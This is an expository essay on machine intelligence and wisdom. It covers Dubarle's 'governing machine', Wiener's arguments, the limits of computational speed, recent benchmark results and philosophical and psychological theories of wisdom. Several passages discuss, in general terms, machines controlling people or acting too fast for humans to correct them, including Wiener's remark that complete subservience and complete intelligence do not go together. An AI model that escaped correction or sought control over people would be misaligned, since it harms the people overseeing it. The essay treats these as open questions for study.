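# Machine intelligence, human wisdom and control over people

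## The dispute and its terms

Computers calculate faster than people do, and people have disagreed about what follows from that since the first computers ran. Some hold that even a fast machine lacks wisdom, because it can work out how to do something but has no grasp of whether it is worth doing. Others worry more that a very intelligent machine might come to control people, or that governments and companies already control people with machines that are not very intelligent. The dispute is therefore about whether machines lack judgement and whether computational power gives them or their owners control over people.

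### A machine for governing

Both questions were in print by the end of 1948. On 28 December, *Le Monde* published a review of Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and theologian with a keen interest in logic. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had proposed cybernetics as a single science of control and communication in animals and machines. In *La machine à gouverner*, a history of the review, Triclot (2010) counts it among the first responses to the book in the general press. Hardly any computers existed at the time, and the first machine that would now be called a computer had probably run in Manchester in June 1948.

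Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French campaign group hostile to digital technology, reprints Dubarle's text in full in *Règne machinal* (2021). The text begins with new devices that gather information and process it until they reach a result, which can be a decision as easily as a piece of knowledge. Anti-aircraft crews already used such devices to predict where a plane would be. Economies and public opinion also show statistical regularities, so one could imagine a machine that collects figures on production and markets, allows for average human psychology, and works out how a situation will probably develop. The mathematician John von Neumann had also shown how to treat conflicts as games, in which each player's best move depends on what the others do, so perhaps the machine could find the best move for a government. Dubarle called it the *machine à gouverner*, the governing machine. A state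 that owned one could leave every other player a choice between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, without using force from outside the game.

Dubarle wrote in French that the machine would make the state the player *le plus avisé*, the shrewdest or most prudent. Wiener's English translation has "best-informed". A person can be very well informed without being at all prudent, and a good part of the dispute concerns that difference.

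Dubarle did not expect the machine soon. The volume of data was one obstacle, but a worse one was that human affairs resemble games with incomplete rules, which change as the players react to each result. The Gallup poll had just failed to predict President Truman's election. He saw only two ways prediction could become stable. Either most players stay unaware of what is happening and skilled players exploit this, or the players have enough goodwill to hand their decisions to one or a few privileged leaders. Both conditions depend on the people being governed, so faster hardware would not bring about either. The risk he saw was a world state that would make Hobbes's Leviathan, the all-powerful sovereign of seventeenth-century political theory, seem mild.

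Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, quoted the review at length but disagreed about where the danger lay. In the revised edition of 1954, he wrote that the real danger was that "a human being or a block of human beings" might use governing machines, "though helpless by themselves", to "increase their control over the rest of the human race". He did not fear that the machine would "achieve autonomous control over humanity", because it was "far too crude and imperfect" to show even "a one-thousandth part" of a person's independent, purposeful behaviour. He also warned that political leaders might try to control populations without machines, through techniques as "narrow and indifferent to human possibility" as if they had been devised mechanically.

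The passage is less absolute than it looks, because it applies only to the machines of Wiener's day. He went on to say that people have escaped domination "so far" because the machine "cannot yet" allow for the great range of probability in human life. He also thought that both sides in the Cold War already had something like the governing machine, in which "a machine-like group of men", as he called them, made plans using game theory. He considered armies and corporations that use people as cogs to be machines too, and thought it made little difference that their parts were flesh and blood.

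Dubarle then grew less alarmed and Wiener more so. In the journal *Esprit* in September 1950, as Triclot recounts, Dubarle assured readers that the resources for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and may be dangerous for that reason. His evidence was a checkers (draughts) program that adjusted its own scoring of positions from the record of past games, and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. In the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that the social dangers he had warned of "have risen well above the horizon". Within about ten years, he had stopped relying on any reassurance in his own phrase "far too crude".

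### What the words mean

Calculation is reaching a result by carrying out definite steps on symbols or numbers, whether or not anyone wrote the steps down as rules. A chess program is the standard example. The one Wiener sketched examines every possibility two moves ahead, scores each resulting position, and plays towards the best score. Computational power is the number of elementary operations a system can perform in a given time. It limits how far ahead such a program can look, because the number of operations needed rises steeply with each extra move. Wiener judged two moves feasible on the machines of the day, three enormously harder, and a whole game of some fifty moves hopeless.

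A language model, the basis of today's chatbots, is a system that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. It consists largely of adjustable numbers, often many billions. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the word or fragment that actually came next more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, developers usually train the model further on set tasks and on ratings of its answers. To write a reply, the model generates one word or fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats. An agent is a language model that also uses tools, such as a web browser, to pursue a task. A language model can compose a letter of condolence although nobody wrote a rule for doing so, and every step in producing the letter is arithmetic.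 It therefore calculates, in the sense used here, just as the chess program does.

Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and learn across many domains. A chess program has little of it because it can only play chess. A superintelligence would far exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Some authors instead define intelligence as success in reaching goals. This matters because, if controlling people helps one reach goals, that definition comes close to making intelligent beings powerful by definition.

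Judgement is deciding well in a particular case where no rule settles what to do. A judge deciding which parent a child will live with must put the child's interests first, but that rule leaves nearly everything open. Wisdom is broader, and philosophers and psychologists dispute its details. A working definition is good judgement about what is worth pursuing and how to live and act, including awareness of what one does not know. A judge may decide each case well and still spend a career on a court that should not exist. Wiener described a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player-piano and cared a great deal about the mechanism but nothing for the music. He said that such people have "know-how" but lack "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be.

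Power over people is the ability to change what they do by persuasion, reward, force or authority. Authority is power that rests on others accepting a right to command. Theorists dispute the definition of power too. A tax office, for example, can fine people and pay them refunds, and most of them accept its right to collect taxes. Control is power that is lasting and reliable enough to keep people's conduct within limits the controller sets. The tax office has control because people file returns every year and employers report wages, whereas a mugger has power over a stranger for only a minute or two. Both power and control differ from capability, which is what a system can do when given the means and permission. Software that can detect false tax returns has a capability, but it can take money from an evader's account only if a statute allows it and the bank complies.

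### Three arguments

With the terms fixed, it is possible to write out the arguments that people usually run together. Argument A concerns wisdom:

- A1. Machines only calculate.
- A2. Wisdom is not calculation.
- A3. So machines lack wisdom.

On the broad definition of calculation, A1 is hard to deny for digital computers, so the argument depends mainly on A2. A2 is true if it means only that wisdom and calculation are different notions, but that is not enough to support the conclusion. Chess and addition are also different notions, yet the program plays chess largely by adding up scores. The argument needs the stronger claim that no process built out of calculation could ever amount to wisdom. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, later defended a claim of this kind about choosing.

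Wiener's own version, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), was more cautious. He granted that the machine is faster and more uniform, but said the brain's chief advantage was its ability to handle "vague ideas, as yet imperfectly defined". His examples were poems and novels, which he said "any computer would have to reject as formless". He rightly limited part of the claim to the computers of his day, since poems and novels are now ordinary input for a language model. This ground for A no longer holds, even for someone who thinks poorly of what the models produce.

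Argument B concerns control:

- B1. More computational power gives more intelligence.
- B2. More intelligence gives more control over people.
- B3. So more computational power gives more control over people.

The conclusion leaves open who gets control. If the machine obeys, its owner does. In 1960 Wiener doubted that obedience would last, drawing an analogy with slavery. Masters want slaves to be intelligent enough to help but also subservient, and "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that many clever Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans must in practice have directed their masters. The example illustrates B2 vividly, but he offered it as a supposition about antiquity and cited no instances. It also counts partly against B2, because a philosopher who dominated his master's decisions remained a slave under laws that his intelligence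 did not change.

The same article contains a different worry that people easily mistake for B. Wiener pointed out that a machine can escape human correction without exceeding human intelligence if it acts faster than anyone can follow. In his example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt with bottles he cannot sell because he learns six months late that he should have stopped. The owner has lost control of the machine, but the machine has not gained control over him or anyone else. Evidence that people cannot restrain a system in time is serious evidence of danger, but it is not enough to establish B3.

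Argument C starts from institutions:

- C1. People in institutions already use machines to control other people.
- C2. The machines they use are neither wise nor independent.
- C3. So control over people by means of machines requires no wise or independent machine.

This is Wiener's reply to Dubarle with the steps filled in. A single real case is enough to establish C3, so C is much the easiest of the three to defend. It still needs evidence that the case involves control in the full sense and that the machines contribute to it. Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's school for senior civil servants, tried to provide that evidence in a *Le Monde* article of October 1980, which the campaign group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprint beside Dubarle's. He counted 120,000 automated files on people in France, with the average French person appearing in two hundred of them. He argued that slow paperwork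 had once let people escape regulation and that computers were making this harder. He concluded that governing machines make those who hold them more effective but not more reflective or wiser. The campaign group's own example is the health pass of 2021, a code that shows green or red when a doorkeeper scans it.

Wiener also offered a motive. He said that people who seek power have always been impatient with human subordinates, who are undependable, and are delighted to find a machine that will do the same work while "never talking back".

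A and B can both be false. A machine might decide custody cases as well as the best judge alive, but have no officers to enforce its rulings and no public that accepts them. Its judgement would come from calculation, so the strong reading of A2 would fail. It would be highly intelligent but control nobody, so B2 would fail too. The tax office would still match wage reports against returns, so C would be unaffected. C is also compatible with either argument being true. A and B can even be true together, in which case people would face a machine that controls them but has no judgement about what is worth doing.

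People nevertheless offer A as reassurance against B, arguing that the machine will never be in charge because it has no wisdom. This argument assumes that whatever controls people must have wisdom, or at least judgement. C weakens that assumption but does not refute it. In a tax office, the software can do without judgement because officials supply whatever the work demands. A machine acting alone would need either judgement of its own or a population it could rule without any. Dubarle's two conditions, that people do not notice or that they defer, describe such a population fairly well.

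## What faster calculation achieves

A superintelligent machine calculates, but it does not follow that speed is its only advantage over a person, as people imply when they call it "only a fast calculator." Such machines could also outnumber people, or think in ways that no person can.

### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated these possibilities in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. It excels at tasks that its members can divide up and do at the same time, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in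 practice.

A lawyer who thought ten thousand times faster could do a year's work in about 53 minutes, but she would still have to wait for the court. Her brief would be only as good as one an ordinary lawyer wrote in a year. Ten thousand ordinary lawyers might also finish within the hour, but only if the case could be divided into ten thousand parts to be worked on separately. Neither speed nor extra lawyers would help if the case depended on something no lawyer could understand in any length of time.

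The phrase "only a fast calculator" therefore describes the speed form. Computing power can also go toward the other two forms. A firm with more computers can run more copies of a model at once, and can train a different model that does things the old one could not do at any speed.

### How computation becomes ability

On a faster machine, Wiener's chess program would look further ahead but still score positions by the same formula. Training changes the formula. With more computation, developers can adjust more numbers in a language model against more text. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at set tasks and an automatic procedure makes the steps in successful attempts more probable. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship model, credits both kinds of training. The checkers program that impressed Wiener in 1960 did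 something similar on a tiny scale.

Computation also helps after training has ended. A model can write out long working before it answers, trying an approach, finding a mistake and starting again. It can also attempt the same problem many times, though the gains from repeated attempts usually flatten. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on a set of very hard mathematics problems 32 times. Each doubling of the number of attempts solved fewer new problems than the last, and the total appeared to level off below 50%. Across all their runs, the models Epoch had tested had together solved 57% of the problems. The researcher guessed that even endless repetition would leave that combined total below 70%.

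That was the ceiling for the models of the time. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, and models taking it may search the web and run code, although the problems are not public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in one run and 17% over two. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for the later GPT-5.4 Pro. By September 2026 OpenAI was claiming 98% for GPT-6 Astra. That figure is not exactly comparable with the earlier ones, because Epoch had corrected the problem set in June. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. For GPT-5.4 Pro, at least, there was no sign that this access helped, because it solved 55% of the problems Epoch had held back and 25% of the others.

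Fast calculation may seem less suited to ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, than to mathematics. The test is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the human number of actions divided by the machine's, then squared, up to a maximum of 1. A machine that needs 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 1%. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score, but pressing every button to see what happens lowers it a lot. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and no leading model reached 1%.

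On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 test with the standard setup and 99.9% with different software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both setups. The standard one, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies, lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, the provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. By 4 December the standard scores had risen again. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a report for a small Pakistani technology site, gives 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached 100% with the adapter.

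In these runs, better memory raised Astra's score more than extra reasoning did, and it cost less. In the standard setup, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off. On the games that both setups solved, the adapter runs generated about half as much text. Astra also did not win by trying everything. On 96% of levels, Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in the number of actions used.

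ARC Prize itself notes that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and it does not claim that Astra matches human intelligence in general. There is also some evidence that developers train for this style of puzzle. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, nearly four times the previous record, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a much smaller gain on a private set of puzzle games. On one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor.

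Physical tasks lag further behind. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine models write code to steer a simulated humanoid robot. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71 out of 100, with partial credit. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine crossed a warehouse perfectly, but none got any laundry into the washing machine.

### Where extra speed buys little

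Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, has long doubted that more thinking must bring more results. Kelly (2017) listed five assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI and said that no evidence yet supported them. One was that intelligence can expand without limit. Nobody has found a general limit, but for some kinds of problem researchers can calculate how little a faster machine would gain.

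Some problems consist of *n* yes-or-no choices, such as which of *n* possible power stations to build, where the value of each depends on all the others. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. A machine that checks a billion combinations a second can check every combination of 30 choices in about one second, but 60 choices take it 36 years. A machine a million times faster can handle 50 choices in a second. A speedup of that size always adds about 20 choices, because 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. A hundred choices would still take the faster machine about 40 million years.

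Many problems can be handled without checking every combination. An approximate answer is often good enough. Searching a whole game of chess is still infeasible, yet programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s by searching part of the way and estimating the rest. Sometimes a better method removes the difficulty altogether. Linear programming finds the best mix of quantities when the goal and the constraints are all simple weighted sums. Until 1979, it had no method guaranteed to avoid an explosion in running time as problems grew. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Solving Linear Programs* reported that year's breakthrough by Leonid Khachiyan, a young Soviet mathematician whose method has a running time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. George Dantzig, who had founded much of the field, said "I feel stupid that I didn't see it" (INFORMS, 2026).

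Better methods do not always exist, though. Some press coverage wrongly connected Khachiyan's result with the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Linear programming alone cannot directly solve that problem. For many such problems, a proposed answer is easy to check, but nobody knows a method for finding one that is fast in every case. Most computer scientists suspect that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. A superintelligence might find one if it exists, but if none does, it will have to approximate as people do.

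A problem can also defeat speed without exploding. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether computers could have planned the Soviet economy. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, treated the plan as a linear programming problem with *n* quantities to choose and *m* constraints, where the planners will accept a result within ε of the best. The best guarantee he knew of put the number of steps in proportion to

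(*m* + *n*)<sup>3/2</sup> × *n*<sup>2</sup> × log(1/ε).

If the number of constraints grows along with the number of quantities, the number of calculations grows as *n*<sup>3.5</sup>. A machine a million times faster can then solve a problem only about 52 times larger in the same time, because 52<sup>3.5</sup> is roughly a million.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously supposed that a desktop computer could solve a planning problem of that size in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With a thousand locations, there are 12 billion quantities to plan, and the computer would need about a thousand years. A computer a million times faster would need about nine hours, which makes that plan feasible. But if the planners also want to plan by date,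 and the number of combinations of place and date reaches a million, even the faster computer would need about 32 million years.

Approximation helps much less here than it does in chess. The tolerance ε enters the formula only through a logarithm, so accepting an error a thousand times larger, say one part in a thousand instead of one in a million, only halves the work. The plan is also hard to divide among computers because every industry draws on the same supply of labour. Planners could ignore these connections and let each computer plan its own part, but Shalizi pointed out that each computer would then be much like a firm, and the mismatches between their plans much like the disorder of a market. A better method is the most promising option. If the work grew only as *n*<sup>2</sup>, a millionfold speed-up would allow a problem a thousand times larger. But real production also has fixed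 costs, such as a flight that costs nearly as much empty as full. Linear programming cannot handle these, and no general fast method exists for problems that include them.

Planners also need true figures, but factory managers lie about what they have and what they can make, and Shalizi saw no good mathematical remedy for that. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a later essay on the same history, mentions a researcher who complained that cleaning the data took up 90% of his time, which left only 10% that a faster computer could have sped up.

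### Forecasts that run out

Bad data do even more harm in a chaotic system, where small errors grow exponentially. The weather is the usual example. The Lyapunov time, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is the time in which a small error grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.72. If the error at the start is δ, the largest tolerable error is Δ and the Lyapunov time is τ, the forecast stays useful for about

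τ × ln(Δ/δ).

Making the starting error a thousand times smaller extends the forecast by τ × ln(1000), or about 6.9 Lyapunov times. If the Lyapunov time is two days, that is about two weeks. Another thousandfold improvement would probably be much harder to achieve and would add only two more weeks. Faster computing alone achieves less than this, because a large part of the starting error comes from the instruments. A faster machine can use finer steps and process more readings, but it cannot recover details that nobody measured.

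Forecasters get around part of this by running the same model many times from slightly different starting points and counting how often it rains. The odds can remain informative after any single forecast has become worthless. People also often don't need to predict a system they can keep adjusting. A cyclist on a windy road cannot foresee the gusts, but stays upright by correcting for each one as it comes. Speed helps here because quick corrections can be small. But the cyclist has to be holding the handlebars, and a machine that is good at steering likewise needs continuous access to whatever it steers. That access depends on permission and equipment as much as intelligence. How predictable people are is a separate, empirical question.

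### Waiting for the world

Much work consists partly of thinking and partly of waiting for something else. Suppose a project takes ten years, and one of those years goes on waiting for experiments to finish or for other people to reply. If the thinking becomes ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 years. If it becomes a thousand times faster, the project takes a year and about three days. No speed of thought can bring it below a year, so the whole project can never go more than ten times faster. In general, if a fraction *p* of the work is thinking and it becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

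1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

This is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the point about parallel processors in 1967.

In *Thinkism*, an essay on his website The Technium, Kelly considers a story in which a superhuman machine works out protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories, and has the parts for advanced nanotechnology two days later. He uses "thinkism" as a disparaging name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems. He argues that nobody can work out how a cell ages by reading everything already published, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a cell's metabolism cannot be rushed. Kelly accepts that a super-AI would speed up science but denies that the results would be instant.

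One reply is that researchers could simulate the cell instead of growing it. Kelly answers that they would still have to test the simulation against real cells, at the speed of real cells. He is right, but once a model has proved reliable, it can replace many experiments. For example, DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts how many proteins fold in minutes or hours. Although its training depended on decades of laboratory measurements, as Kelly would expect, it has spared biologists a great deal of further laboratory work. Laboratories can also run many experiments at once, which helps when there are many things to test but does not shorten any single experiment, such as a five-year study of ageing.

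The disagreement is largely about how much of the time that progress takes is spent waiting. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) suggested that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. If thinking takes up 99% of the time, faster thinking can speed up progress at most a hundredfold, and if it takes up half, at most twofold. Neither Kelly nor Bostrom measured the waiting fraction, and it surely differs between fields. It is close to zero in pure mathematics, which may be one reason why machines have advanced so quickly there, but waiting takes up most of a drug trial.

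Slow thinking sometimes holds up physical work. The robotics project Robocurve had GPT-6 Astra direct robot arms to stand three bottles upright, as Laurente-Ticong also reports. With the original controls, the arms kept pausing for the model's next response. New tools let the same model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and successes rose from five in ten to all ten. A faster model would presumably also have saved time with the original controls.

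### What speed alone implies

Premise B1, that more computational power gives more intelligence, is fairly well supported as a claim about training and less well supported as a claim about running an existing model for longer. It also leaves out other sources of improvement. On ARC-AGI-2, an older test made of visual puzzles, the winning score in ARC Prize's public competition rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, according to Faisal. Competitors work under strict limits on computing, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Their methods had improved, as had the open-source models they could build on, and the speed of their hardware does not account for most of the change.

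For argument A, this means that "it only calculates" is a poor guide to what a machine will fail at. Someone who knew in March 2026 that the leading models were calculators, and knew exactly how fast they were, could not have inferred that they would fail nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 that month and solve most of it by December. The limits described above come from the problems themselves, so they would apply to a human genius or a committee as much as to a computer.

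Faster calculation also doesn't settle what a plan should aim for. Before a computer could calculate Shalizi's plan, somebody would have to specify how many nappies a bed sheet is worth, and do the same for every other pair of goods. Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet mathematician who pioneered linear programming, assumed that planners had already fixed the proportions, say three nappies to every towel, but the planners would still have had to choose them. People disagree about such weights because they want different things. A faster computer would find the best plan for a given set of weights sooner, but if the weights were bad, the plan would be bad too.

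## What wisdom and judgement are

A planner who can find the best plan for any set of weights, good or bad, has what Aristotle called cleverness in *Nicomachean Ethics*. He did not count this as wisdom. Most later writers have agreed with him, but they disagree about what else wisdom requires.

### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle described cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set oneself. He thought it deserved praise if the goal was noble, but was "mere smartness" if the goal was bad. Practical wisdom (phronesis) requires cleverness, since someone who keeps choosing means that fail does not deliberate well. But it also requires good goals, and Aristotle concluded that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

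Aristotle's argument starts from the way people reason about action. They begin with a premise about what is best and work from there to something they can do. Vice corrupts that premise. A miser may reason faultlessly about how to save money and still be wrong about what money is for, in which case better reasoning only makes him a more successful miser. Aristotle said that a clever bad man can get exactly what he set out to get, and yet have "got for himself a great evil". The argument assumes that bad people are always mistaken about what is good, but some seem to know what is good and not care.

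Aristotle also had a test for telling practical wisdom from skill. In a skill, he said, someone who errs on purpose is better than someone who errs by accident, but in practical wisdom the reverse is true. A pianist who deliberately plays a wrong note to show a pupil what it sounds like is better than one who plays it by mistake. Someone who deliberately wrecks a friendship is less wise than someone who does it by misjudging a joke.

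Aristotle observed that young people become good mathematicians, but nobody expects to find a young person with practical wisdom, because it depends on particular facts that people learn only from experience. In his example, someone who knows only that chicken is healthy is more likely to make people healthy than someone who knows that light meat is healthy but not which meats are light.

He did not contrast wisdom with calculation, though. He placed practical wisdom in what he called the calculative part of the soul, and wrote that "to deliberate and to calculate are the same thing". By calculation he meant any reasoning about what to do, which is broader than carrying out definite steps on symbols, so the remark does not refute premise A2, that wisdom is not calculation. But it does not support A2 either. The clever bad man's fault is in his ends, and he may calculate perfectly.

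Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, makes a similar distinction for AI systems. He uses "intelligence" for accepting and pursuing a goal, and "wisdom" for asking whether anyone should pursue it at all. He considers the objection that wisdom is only more intelligence. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent agent would look further ahead, consider the people affected and avoid damage it could not undo, because these things affect whether it succeeds at whatever it is doing. Chang replies that as long as the goal stays fixed, pursuing it harder gives the agent no authority to question it.

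The reply works if intelligence means success in reaching goals, because questioning a goal then falls outside intelligence by definition. If intelligence means general problem-solving ability, an intelligent agent might also work out whether a goal is worth having. But it might correctly conclude that its goal isn't worth having and still pursue it, which is the same gap as in Aristotle's argument.

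### Kant's regress

Aristotle used the word "judgement" for correctly telling what is equitable. He defined equity as correcting a law when its general wording gives the wrong answer in a case the lawmaker did not foresee. Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), explained why adding more rules cannot remove the need for judgement.

However many rules an institution writes, someone must eventually apply one of them without a further rule for applying it. Suppose a hospital rule lets doctors operate without consent in an emergency, and an unconscious violinist arrives with a crushed fingertip. Someone has to decide whether this is an emergency. The hospital could add a second rule defining an emergency as any injury that will cause serious harm if treatment waits, but then someone has to decide whether a stiff finger is serious harm. A third rule might define serious harm by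 its effect on a person's livelihood, but the violinist may work as an accountant and care only about playing.

Kant concluded that judgement, which he called mother-wit, is a special talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. A doctor, judge or statesman may know many excellent rules and still blunder when applying them, because he lacks either the talent or enough practice with real cases.

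The regress shows that judgement involves more than consulting rules. Judgement may still follow a regular process, since people stop the regress every day, presumably through brain processes they could not put into words. Whether a machine could stop it in a similar way is disputed. The regress also does not establish Kant's claim that nobody can teach judgement. Medical schools put students in front of patients and correct their decisions, which looks much like teaching, even if no student could write down everything she has learned.

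### Humility and knowing how to live

Plato's *Apology* gives an older account than Aristotle's. The oracle at Delphi said that nobody was wiser than Socrates. This puzzled Socrates, who thought he lacked wisdom, so he questioned politicians, poets and craftsmen, and found that they claimed to know things they did not. On one reading of the story, people are wise to the extent that they do not believe they know the answers to the deepest questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) gives the counterexample of an honest beginner in philosophy, who correctly admits to knowing none of the answers but is not yet wise.

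Humility and accuracy about one's own knowledge are probably parts of wisdom, but a person can have both and know nothing worth knowing. In *Wisdom*, Whitcomb (2011) imagines someone who knows the exact distance between every two grains of sand on earth, and who knows precisely what she does and does not know, but who might still be unwise.

Most philosophers who now write about wisdom start from knowledge of how to live. Robert Nozick held that wisdom is what people need to understand in order to live well, cope with the central problems and avoid the dangers of their situation. His long list includes knowing which goals matter most, what pursuing them means giving up, and when one has achieved enough of them. Whitcomb objects that none of this is needed, because several different sets of beliefs would probably each be enough for a good life. A midwife in a fishing village and a monk might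 both live well and have little understanding in common. There would then be no one set that everybody needs, and on Nozick's definition nobody would be wise. It is easy to repair the definition by requiring only some set that is enough for living well. Whitcomb thinks a view repaired along these lines is the best of the purely practical ones.

Sharon Ryan once held that a wise person must know how to live well and appreciate the value of doing so. Whitcomb's counterexample is a sage who takes a drug for an otherwise fatal illness and falls into a deep depression as a side effect. He no longer wants a good life or anything else, but he keeps his knowledge and gives good advice when visitors prod him. Whitcomb thinks it unfair to say that the drug has destroyed his wisdom. Defenders of Ryan's second condition answer that a wise person in this state would at least try to get help, and that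 there is something irrational about knowing how to live well and refusing to try. This seems too harsh on the sage, who is ill, though it is a better answer to the case of a healthy person who knows how to live well but makes no effort to do so.

Whitcomb himself thinks there are two kinds of wisdom, one practical and the other consisting of deep knowledge. If two people know equally well how to live, and one of them also understands the fundamental truths of physics or philosophy, he would call that person wiser. Shane Ryan, a different philosopher from Sharon Ryan, disagrees. He denies that knowing a bit more chemistry makes anyone wiser, and thinks there could well have been wise people long before anyone knew much chemistry.

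Stephen Grimm holds that wisdom requires knowing what is important for well-being, where one stands in relation to it, and a strategy for getting it. The second condition excludes a man who has driven away his friends but believes he is popular, even if he knows that friendship matters and how people make friends. The third condition may be too broad. Knowing how to open an emergency airway through the neck matters enormously to someone who cannot breathe, yet two people who differ only in this knowledge hardly differ in wisdom. Grimm could limit wisdom to general knowledge of how to live, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a wise person could then give less useful advice than people expect.

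### Knowledge, expertise and rationality

Knowledge is not enough for wisdom. In *Wisdom*, an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Sharon Ryan notes that some of the most knowledgeable people lack practical sense, and that a person may know a great deal about life and still be wildly reckless.

Expertise is reliable skill in a limited field, so people do not usually ask an expert mechanic for advice about their marriage. Even so, some philosophers think wisdom is a kind of expertise. Jason Swartwood compares it to the decision-making of experienced firefighters, who combine quick intuition with deliberate thought. The comparison explains why experience matters so much. But wisdom includes judging which goals are worthwhile, and a firefighter does not have to work out whether houses are worth saving. Skill also grows through feedback, which is very poor for decisions about how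 to live. A firefighter learns within minutes whether the roof held, whereas parents who choose between two schools never find out how the other one would have gone.

Rationality is harder to separate from wisdom. In a narrow sense, people are rational if their beliefs fit their evidence and their actions fit their beliefs and aims, so even the miser can be rational. In her later work, Sharon Ryan broadens rationality to include wisdom and calls the result deep rationality. A deeply rational person has justified beliefs about many academic subjects and about how to live, including how to live morally. Such a person is also committed to living that way, has very few unjustified beliefs and is sensitive to their own limitations.

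One clear advantage of requiring justified belief instead of knowledge is that Socrates and Confucius can still count as wise, even though they must have had good grounds for many beliefs that science has since shown to be false. The requirement about academic subjects is less convincing, because it would exclude a shepherd who never went to school, however good his advice.

### How psychologists score wisdom

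Psychologists want something they can measure, and their definitions of wisdom are usually less demanding. Grossmann (2024), in *Wisdom*, describes it as sound judgement in complex situations, which draws on intellectual humility and considering different perspectives. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, compare seven psychological theories, three of which are especially useful here.

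Paul Baltes and his colleagues developed the Berlin model, which treats wisdom as expertise in important and difficult matters of life. It has five parts. A wise person knows facts about human nature, has strategies for dealing with life's problems, takes account of people's circumstances, allows for differences in their values, and handles uncertainty. In a typical Berlin test, a participant thinks aloud about a problem such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married at once. Trained raters then score the transcript on each part. A participant who says only that marriage at 15 is wrong gets a low score. Participants do better if they start from the same view but ask whether the girl is terminally ill, has lost her parents, or lives in a culture where people marry young.

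Robert Sternberg's balance theory puts more weight on aims. It defines wisdom as using one's knowledge and skills for the common good, so a brilliant swindler is not wise, however well he understands people. In Sternberg's account, wise people balance their own interests against those of others and of society, over both the short and the long term. They may then adapt to their surroundings, change them or leave.

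Igor Grossmann and other researchers built the common wisdom model partly by asking specialists in the field what they meant by "wisdom". The model has a moral half and a metacognitive half. The moral half includes a concern for truth and the common good. The metacognitive half, which is about monitoring and steering one's own thinking, includes thinking reflectively, seeing a problem from several sides and being aware of the limits of one's knowledge.

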